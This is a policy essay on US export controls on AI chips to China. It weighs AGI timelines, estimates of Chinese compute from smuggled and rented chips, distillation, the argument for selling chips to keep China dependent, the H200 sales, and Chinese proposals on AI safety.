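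Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted timelines have become much shorter since then, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade.

If AGI is two years away, delaying China by a year could decide who gets it first, and China could not build a new chip industry fast enough to undo the delay. If AGI is 15 years away, today's controls will have little direct effect on who gets it first, because China will have had time to build its own factories and stop depending on American suppliers.

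The effect is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that the controls set China back by 12 months if AGI arrives within five years. If it arrives later, China will have replaced the missing chips, and the extra investment that the controls provoked will leave it three months further ahead than it would otherwise have been. If *q* is the probability that AGI arrives within five years, the expected gain in months is:

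12 × *q* − 3 × (1 − *q*)

The expected gain from the controls is positive when *q* is greater than 0.2. Someone who puts *q* at 0.7 expects the controls to gain more than seven months, while someone who puts it at 0.1 expects them to lose a month and a half. They can favour opposite policies even if they agree about what China wants.

The relationship may be more complicated, because frontier models also need more and more chips. In the CSIS paper, Barath Harithas argued that China could match the largest American training runs for a while by combining smuggled chips, weaker chips designed for the Chinese market and chips it makes itself. He expected this to fail by about 2030, when training a single frontier model might take millions of chips. If he is right, the controls will do less than their supporters hope over the next year or two and more after that, until China can make millions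 of good chips a year. The lead argument would then be strongest if AGI is perhaps three to eight years away. However, Harithas was working from projections for the end of 2025, and how long the controls would keep working depends mostly on how fast China's factories improve.

### If China is not racing

Some of the five premises are about technology and others are about what China wants, so evidence that China is not racing affects them differently.

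| Premise | Does it depend on China's intentions? | If China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is near and gives a great advantage | No | Unchanged |
| Compute decides who has it | Only in how hard China works to replace American chips | Mostly unchanged |
| China would catch up and do harm | Yes, though companies could catch up without orders and do harm by accident | Weaker |
| The leader can spend its lead or use it as leverage | Not for safety, which depends on Washington; leverage depends on what Beijing would accept | Unchanged for safety |
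| Restriction provokes nothing worse | Yes, more than any other | Much harder to defend |

If China is not racing, the United States could slow down for a while without the controls, because nobody would be trying hard to overtake it. The controls would then be insurance in case Beijing changed its mind or a company such as DeepSeek reached the frontier anyway. Insurance can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely, but the controls might also increase the danger by persuading Beijing, which had cared mainly about factories, that it needed AGI to be safe from the United States.

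Aschenbrenner avoids this difficulty by arguing that Americans should "operate under the assumption" that they will face an all-out Chinese effort. In the earlier example, that amounts to setting *p*, the probability that China is a determined racer, at 1, so the harm from provoking a race drops out of the calculation. The assumption guards against underestimating China's effort, but not against provoking a race that China was not already determined to run.

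## How far the controls hold back Chinese AI

Supporters of the controls assume that they leave Chinese developers with less compute and therefore worse models. Critics who say the controls pushed China into making its own chips also assume that they hurt Chinese companies, which would otherwise have had little reason to change. The shortage of compute is well documented, although its size depends on what one counts. Its effect on Chinese models is harder to determine, because Chinese developers have found several ways around the controls.

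### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic says that Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire calculated these figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) by multiplying the number of chips each company would make by the performance of each chip.

The performance figures came mostly from the companies' own product plans. For 2026, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips and Nvidia 6.75 million. Huawei would make 30% as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined performance would be only 4% of Nvidia's, because the average Nvidia chip in the calculation is about seven times as powerful. For 2027, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 4 million chips and Nvidia about 10 million, with the average Nvidia chip about 20 times as powerful.

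These assumptions are generous to Huawei. In McGuire's middle estimate, Huawei makes half as many chips, which puts it at under 3% of Nvidia's level, falling to 1% in 2027. Huawei's own target of making 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026 is halfway between the two estimates for that generation.

McGuire took both companies' advertised performance at face value and left out other chipmakers, including Google, whose chips added perhaps a third as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025. More importantly, the calculation covers only new chips from one Chinese company, while Chinese developers also use chips that they imported earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad. The 4% figure is therefore a fair guide to how China would manage if it had to rely on Huawei, but it understates the compute its developers have now.

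### The American lead in compute

Anthropic also cites "one study" for the claim that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. The paper's text does not name the study or explain the method, but readers can check whether the number is plausible against other published estimates.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on eight-bit numbers by that of an H100.

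| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do and also got about 2.8 million, though with even more guesswork.

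ChinaTalk puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the rest of the world has about six times as many as China. If China lost all its rented chips but kept the smuggled ones, it would have about 1.8 million, and the ratio would be about ten to one. A ratio of eleven to one is therefore plausible for chips that already exist, although this compares China with everyone else, not with the United States alone.

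Other estimates of the American lead measure different things. The CSIS paper by Barath Harithas projected a lead of three to one for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million American chips against 4.6 million Chinese ones, but it counted weak and strong chips equally. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, covered only chips made in 2026 and estimated a lead of 21 to 49 times if the United States sold China no chips and stopped all smuggling. The higher number assumes that American developers make full use of the ability of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to calculate much faster with four-bit numbers. With unlimited H200 sales to China, IFP expected the lead in new chips to shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

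Two people can therefore quote leads of three to one and 49 to one while agreeing on how many chips China has. The ratio for new chips matters more over time, because companies add so many each year that older chips soon make up a small share of the total.

### The gap between the best models

Since 2023, the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

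In July 2026 the gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to have almost closed. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, such as making spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%.

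Two months later the gap looked much bigger. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. In late October, Artificial Analysis had added harder software, science and reasoning tasks and more private questions to the index. On the old version, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world. 祁, who runs an AI start-up, thinks the new version is fairer, because developers now care most about whether a model can do long and difficult work by itself.

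The gap between two models' test scores depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and ten hard ones. One model gets 98 right and another gets 92, so the second looks about 6% worse. But if both answered all the easy questions correctly, the first got eight of the hard ones right and the second got two.

The gap also depends on the kind of work. In July, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American model at office work but was well behind at cyberattacks. The British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed it that month on cyberattack skills, including turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,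 study shows*).

Estimates of the gap also depend on whether models are dated by public release or internal use. In a forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored an American model from February. Another replied that the true gap was about six months because Anthropic was already running Claude Mythos internally in February. American companies now hold back some of their best models, so comparing released models will tend to understate their lead.

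Estimates that Chinese AI is two or three months behind are reasonable for everyday tasks and for the weeks after a strong Chinese release. On the hardest tasks, the gap in late 2026 is probably well over six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the upper end at nine months.

### Smuggled chips

In the biggest smuggling case so far, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American manufacturer Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers. They allege that a front company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. In the indictment, they trace $510 million worth of shipments to China in April and May 2025.

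Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the whole $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then lowered this total to account for chips that may never have reached China and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For a second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells.

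The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling gets caught. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *No Red Flags*, says that Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

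Nanos and colleagues support this with trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, which anyone may sell. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach. The firm finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026 and believes that even more chips arrive through the United States. It sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can check the trade figures more easily than the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

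### Rented chips

Renting probably gives Chinese companies more compute than smuggling does. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese company to use 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 45 times the threshold for the new remote-access rule.

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so the total is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted the chips that American AI companies use and those that belong to companies with no cloud business. That left about 9 million available to rent, which is the most that Chinese companies could be renting. King also added up the deals that journalists have reported to get a minimum of 670,000, which King thinks is close to the true number.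 ChinaTalk estimates about a million.

Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Training mostly needs fast links between the chips themselves, which can all be in one building, so a slow connection to China matters less. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on rented chips, because it thought data would take too long to travel between China and a data centre abroad.

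The new rule already seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

### Distillation

A Chinese developer can also make up for missing chips through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. An American model's outputs contain the results of compute-intensive trial and error, and learning from them takes much less compute than repeating the experiments. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. American companies object when rivals distil their models, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs.

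On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July talks with the Americans, Chinese officials had already defended the practice as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

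Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation helps. American AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate the benefit, and Chinese companies have a reason to play it down. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese developers from building their own data.

Distillation still takes compute, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to limit it too. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because a developer can't copy an ability that no American model has shown. 祁 notes that American companies are now trying to prevent distillation of their models, which would leave Chinese developers more dependent on their own chips, data and ideas.

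### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese executives often say that they are short of compute. DeepSeek has repeatedly called this shortage its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, according to Anthropic. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, by a reporter who toured Chinese AI companies for ten days, also concludes that they are short of compute. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry.

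Executives whose companies are behind have a motive to blame a shortage of chips, and Anthropic has a motive to quote them. Their statements are still fairly good evidence, because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who tend to say the controls are futile. Money was also a constraint. Chan blamed the start-ups' shortage of compute partly on "limited capital resources", though funding rounds have since eased that problem for DeepSeek at least.

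China could use more chips to make up for having weaker ones, but it would have to make the extra chips, and at present it can't make enough for its existing customers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagrees that China is short of compute. In an interview discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he argued that AI work divides easily among many processors, so China could simply use four or ten times as many weaker chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) partly supports this, estimating that 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips might do the work of 100,000 B200s, though with more electricity and harder engineering.

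### Efficiency, open models and Chinese-made chips

Some critics think the controls have made Chinese AI stronger in other ways. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, using data from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They counted "forks", which are copies of a project that developers make to use or change, and compared the weeks around four American policy announcements with the week before each one. The announcements were the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which supports American chipmaking.

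After the announcements, developers the study associates with China made 0.143 more forks (copies) per language-model project per week, or about one more a week for every seven projects. Developers it associates with the United States made 0.012 more. The difference was greatest around the export controls. The study also found that after 2022, Chinese researchers published relatively more papers on ways to save compute, such as compressing models.

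Jin and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with their theory, and there are good reasons for caution. GitHub does not show where most developers are, so they guessed from the time of day, assigning all activity up to hour 17 to China and all later activity to the United States. GitHub records events in Universal Time, and if they used those hours, their "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model about three weeks after the December 2024 controls, which would have produced a burst of Chinese activity even without the controls. Finally, they counted the papers on each topic rather than each topic's share of all papers, at a time when China's total AI research was growing quickly.

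China was promoting open-source AI before the controls, according to the same paper, so the controls seem to have encouraged a shift that Chinese companies had other reasons to make. DeepSeek, for instance, trained V3 and R1 on H800s, the slower chips that Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rules, and had to use them efficiently. Chinese models are not always cheap, however. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

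The controls have given Chinese chipmakers more customers. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and analysts projected that domestic suppliers would have about half of China's market for high-end AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's newest chip performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact".

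The limits on selling chips help Huawei find buyers, but the limits on equipment and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. In 2025 Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, but only enough high-bandwidth memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that McGuire cites. Many of the dies came from Taiwan's TSMC, which made nearly 3 million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. China's chip industry is growing, but so far it has replaced only a small part of what the controls block.

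### What a small gap proves

If Chinese models are only a few months behind after four years of controls, critics can argue that the controls have failed, while supporters can blame leaks in them. ChinaTalk estimates that just over half of China's compute is smuggled or rented, which is good evidence that Chinese developers would have much less compute without the leaks. It doesn't yet show how much worse their models would be.

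McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute has about as much as the leader had 15 months ago. If its methods are also 15 months old, its models should be roughly 15 months behind. If it has the latest methods, and better methods make each chip three times as useful every year, its models should be only eight or nine months behind.

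By the same calculation, a country with an eleventh of the leader's compute would be 20 months behind if its methods are old and 11 months behind if they are up to date. The compute ratios are national, and one well-supplied company could do better. But the estimates suggest that a gap of about seven months is not much smaller than a six-to-one disadvantage would produce when ideas spread quickly. They also suggest that stopping chip leaks would add only about three months to the gap unless it also slowed the spread of methods, through distillation or otherwise. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would probably require both stopping the leaks and slowing the spread of methods.

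A chip shortage may also limit how much China can use its AI models. RAND argues that America's advantage lies in how many AI workers it can run at once. If so, China could build a model as good as the best American one and still get much less work out of its own.

Supporters and critics of the controls can explain almost any gap between American and Chinese AI after the fact. If the gap grows, supporters will say that the controls work, and critics can point to American companies' much larger budgets. 祁 suggests another reason for the gap's growth in late 2026, that American companies now use their own models to improve the next ones. The remote-access rule came too late to have caused that growth.

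The most useful data for settling the argument would be a record of which chips each leading Chinese model was trained on. A model near the frontier that used only Huawei chips would be strong evidence that the controls are failing, while one trained on B200s in Malaysia would be evidence of a leak. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly propose separating what China achieves with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, which depends on how much of its progress comes from following those companies.

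Test results could help separate the effect of distillation from other causes of progress. A developer that relies on distillation should do worst on abilities that American companies have kept from the public. Kimi K3's weak score on cyberattacks fits that pattern, but Moonshot may just have put more effort into office work, which more customers pay for.

The remote-access rule should be the best test of the controls. If rented chips matter as much as supporters think, companies that depend on them, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, should fall behind Chinese rivals that train mostly at home. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would also remove the effect of American spending. Existing suppliers have until February to get a licence, and a new model takes months to train, so results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

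## The argument for selling chips to keep China dependent

Some Americans who want to beat China in AI think chip controls make this harder. In their view, the United States wins if most of the world's AI runs on American chips and software, so it should want Chinese companies as customers. According to this dependence argument, China will keep relying on American chips if it can buy them, but will otherwise build a rival industry and eventually export its products.

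### Huang's and Sacks's case

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made this argument for years. In a July 2025 CNN interview quoted in Carpenter's *Jensen Huang in 2025* (2026), he said he wanted the "American tech stack to be the global standard". A tech stack is everything an AI product runs on, from chips to programming tools and models. He said America would need the world's AI developers to achieve this, and that half of them were in China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

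Most AI developers write code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, its programming platform, and moving that code to a Huawei chip can take a lot of rewriting and testing. The more code a company has written for CUDA, the harder it is to switch. But a company that can't buy Nvidia chips has to switch anyway, and the tools its engineers build to do so make switching easier for the next company. Huang has also warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

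David Sacks made the same case from inside the White House. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

Nvidia and AMD would earn the money from these sales. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed tighter controls. Sacks, a venture capitalist, has invested in Amazon and Meta, but both companies compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips, so it isn't obvious that they would gain from the sales.

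Most people who make the argument don't want to sell China everything. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in September 2025 that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The idea is to sell chips good enough to stop Chinese companies from switching to Huawei, but not good enough to let them catch up. This gets harder as Huawei improves. Its newest chip already comes close to the H200, so the H200 may soon be too weak to keep customers. The next step up is Blackwell, which Congress is close to barring from China.

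### China as a rival for customers

The dependence argument assumes that China is mainly a commercial rival, competing for market share over decades. If AGI were two years away and a small lead in chips would decide who got it, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2035 would hardly matter. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. That judgement looks much less plausible now that AI helps to build its own successors. But the dependence argument could hold even if AGI came soon, provided its effects spread slowly.

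China's adoption-first strategy fits this picture of a commercial rival, but that doesn't mean China would accept dependence on foreign chips. A government that wants AI in every factory and hospital has a good reason to keep a foreign power from controlling its chip supply.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson's version of the argument relies less on China's cooperation. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes his proposal to sell China finished chips while tightening controls on the equipment for making them. Chinese companies could then buy good chips but would struggle to make their own.

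Thompson also thinks that dependence makes war over Taiwan less likely. If Chinese companies need chips from TSMC's Taiwanese factories, a war that destroyed those factories would hurt China as well as the United States. Cutting China off from TSMC weakens that deterrent. The deterrent wouldn't require the United States to threaten to stop sales, though AI chips would be only a small part of what China would lose in such a war.

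### Four premises and the objections to them

The dependence argument has four premises: China would stay reliant on American chips if it could buy them, sales would weaken Huawei, the revenue would fund American research, and the chips sold would not enable China to close the gap in AI.

Critics of the first claim say that Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, opposes the controls but points to the $47 billion chip fund that China launched in May 2024 and to its efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia. Using China's reliance as leverage is also a problem, because Washington has leverage only if it might stop the sales, and the more likely that looks, the less Beijing will want to rely on them. Sacks's version of the argument avoids this problem because he values the market share for its own sake.

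Nvidia's sales in China take business from Huawei only if the buyers would otherwise have bought Huawei's chips, and Huawei can't yet make enough for its existing customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 3 million AI chips a year and Chinese factories can make 1 million. Nvidia could sell them 2 million without taking any orders from Huawei. Huawei would start to lose orders once it had chips to spare, and by then Beijing could close the market to Nvidia. It is more plausible that sales would hurt Huawei's software, because engineers who keep using CUDA have little reason to improve the alternatives.

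The revenue has been small so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is about 4% of Nvidia's total revenue of $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. When American makers of chip equipment lost Chinese business to the controls, sales to customers elsewhere made up for the loss within a few quarters, according to an analysis cited by ICLE. And if Nvidia can already sell every chip TSMC makes for it, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else. Sales to China could be far higher than $2.4 billion a quarter, but only if both governments opened the market.

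The fourth premise conflicts with the others. The United States would have to sell China a lot of chips to make it dependent or hurt Huawei, but it could sell only a few if it wanted to protect its lead. IFP estimates that unlimited H200 sales would remove most of the American lead in new chips.

### The H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its weaker H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. Huang argued to Trump that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if China went without them. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

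Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were so angry that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20, Phenomenal World reports, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. The essay links their anger to memories of the 19th century, when British gunships forced China to accept opium imports. The policy became much less likely to work once a cabinet secretary had stated its aim on television.

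On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2026, with security conditions and a review of each application. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States, pay a 25% import tariff and then send them to China.

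By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, counting both H200s and a roughly comparable AMD chip, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

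Beijing was largely responsible for the delay. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large imports, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted the companies to run models on Chinese chips.

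The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so each one counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. For scale, ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| H200s and similar chips | Number | Share of China's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | more than 3.4 million | more than 120% |
| Commerce approved by May 2026 | 879,868 | 31% |
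| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | 21% |
| Beijing might admit | fewer than 200,000 | less than 7% |

The Hong Kong figure is the least certain. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would cover only about 80,000 chips, so either the sources overestimated the stockpile or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sold. But according to all the reports, Beijing was holding back imports.

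On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

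### What is left of the dependence argument

Chinese companies still seemed to want Nvidia's chips, although Bessent's remark could suggest they had lost interest. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that complies with the controls, worth over $35 billion at list price. Huang is right about the demand, but his argument fails, at least for the H200, because the Chinese government won't let companies buy as many as they want.

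The Chinese government also chooses which kind of dependence to accept. It lets in some American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tries to reserve the work of running models for domestic suppliers. This helps Chinese developers while preserving much of Huawei's market. For the United States, this could be worse than either a ban or an open market, although the number of chips involved is small so far.

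The RTX Pro 5500 orders will be a better test of the dependence argument. If Beijing lets in 3 million of these chips, Chinese developers will have good reason to keep writing for CUDA, and the argument will look much stronger. If Beijing blocks these chips too, the argument will have very little support left.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports are also evidence that China is not racing to build AGI, so they weaken the case for a ban as well as the case for selling. China seems to be the patient commercial rival that Sacks and Huang describe, and such a rival can wait for its own chips rather than depend on American ones.

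### Whether the bans taught Beijing not to buy

Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing refuses American chips because of the controls. A Chinese company that planned around the H20 in early 2025 lost its supply in April and was offered it again in July, so it had good reason to look for another supplier. Mueller argues that the United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers.

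This argument is more convincing about Chinese companies than about the Chinese state. The companies preferred Nvidia for as long as they could buy from it, and many still do. But the government set up its first large chip fund in 2014, eight years before the US controls on AI chips. American restrictions on the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 probably made the government more determined, but it had already decided that China needed its own chips.

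Even if the reply is right, it is mainly an argument against having imposed the 2022 controls. Lifting them now would restore China's reliance on American chips only if Beijing expected the next president and Congress to keep allowing sales. No American official can credibly promise that, because Congress is about to write new limits into law.

### The split in the administration

By November 2026 the Trump administration was openly divided, mostly over how strictly to enforce the controls. Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put the chip-rental company Megaspeed on an export control list. Catalini and Rugaber report in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that he told CNBC, "Commerce has the pen". Curi and Caputo (2026) found in *Scoop* that the Commerce Department had not added any company to the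 Entity List in more than a year. They also reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting, which the department denies.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a *Washington Post* report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions, and that Lutnick had objected that they would start a trade war. This differs from the reason for leniency Lutnick gave in 2025, because protecting a trade truce makes sense whether or not Chinese developers become "addicted" to American technology. Trump said he understood "both sides" and worried about a "blow-up with China". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had complained in July that Trump was using the controls as a bargaining chip.

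Bessent supported restricting the newest chips to protect the American lead in AI, but he was willing to sell older ones and did not ask for an end to H200 sales. On 20 November, days after BIS issued the remote-access rule his department had helped write, he said the "proper chip restrictions" were in place and played down his differences with Lutnick. He described the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy and thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. He also called the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and may decide the future of the truce Lutnick wanted to protect.

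## Chinese offers to cooperate on AI safety

Trump and Xi have discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, and Xi has repeatedly called for the two countries to guard against its risks together. His offers matter for chip policy because one reason for wanting a long American lead is that neither country could safely slow down with the other close behind. If China would accept shared limits, the United States would need less of a lead. But if China talks about safety mainly to get chips, the United States could loosen its controls and get very little in return.

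### What China has proposed

China's fullest set of proposals is a 13-point plan from July 2025, published in English as Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of it concerns development, including data centres, training data, energy and the use of AI in industry. Point 10 is about safety, although the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and the English version mostly uses "security". China proposes testing AI systems for risks, regulating them by level of risk, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. It also wants more research into why models produce the answers they do, known as interpretability.

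A later point in the plan mentions "mutual recognition platforms" for safety assessments, where countries would accept one another's test results. This could be a serious form of cooperation, since the United States and China would first have to agree on what to test and how. But the plan lists it among ways to help developing countries, alongside training courses and joint laboratories. China did not offer to limit any model or to let foreigners inspect its data centres. It called on countries to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers", which is easy to read as an objection to export controls.

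A year later, Xi gave safety more prominence. He made four proposals in his Shanghai speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). In the second, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the DigiChina forum on the speech that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing.

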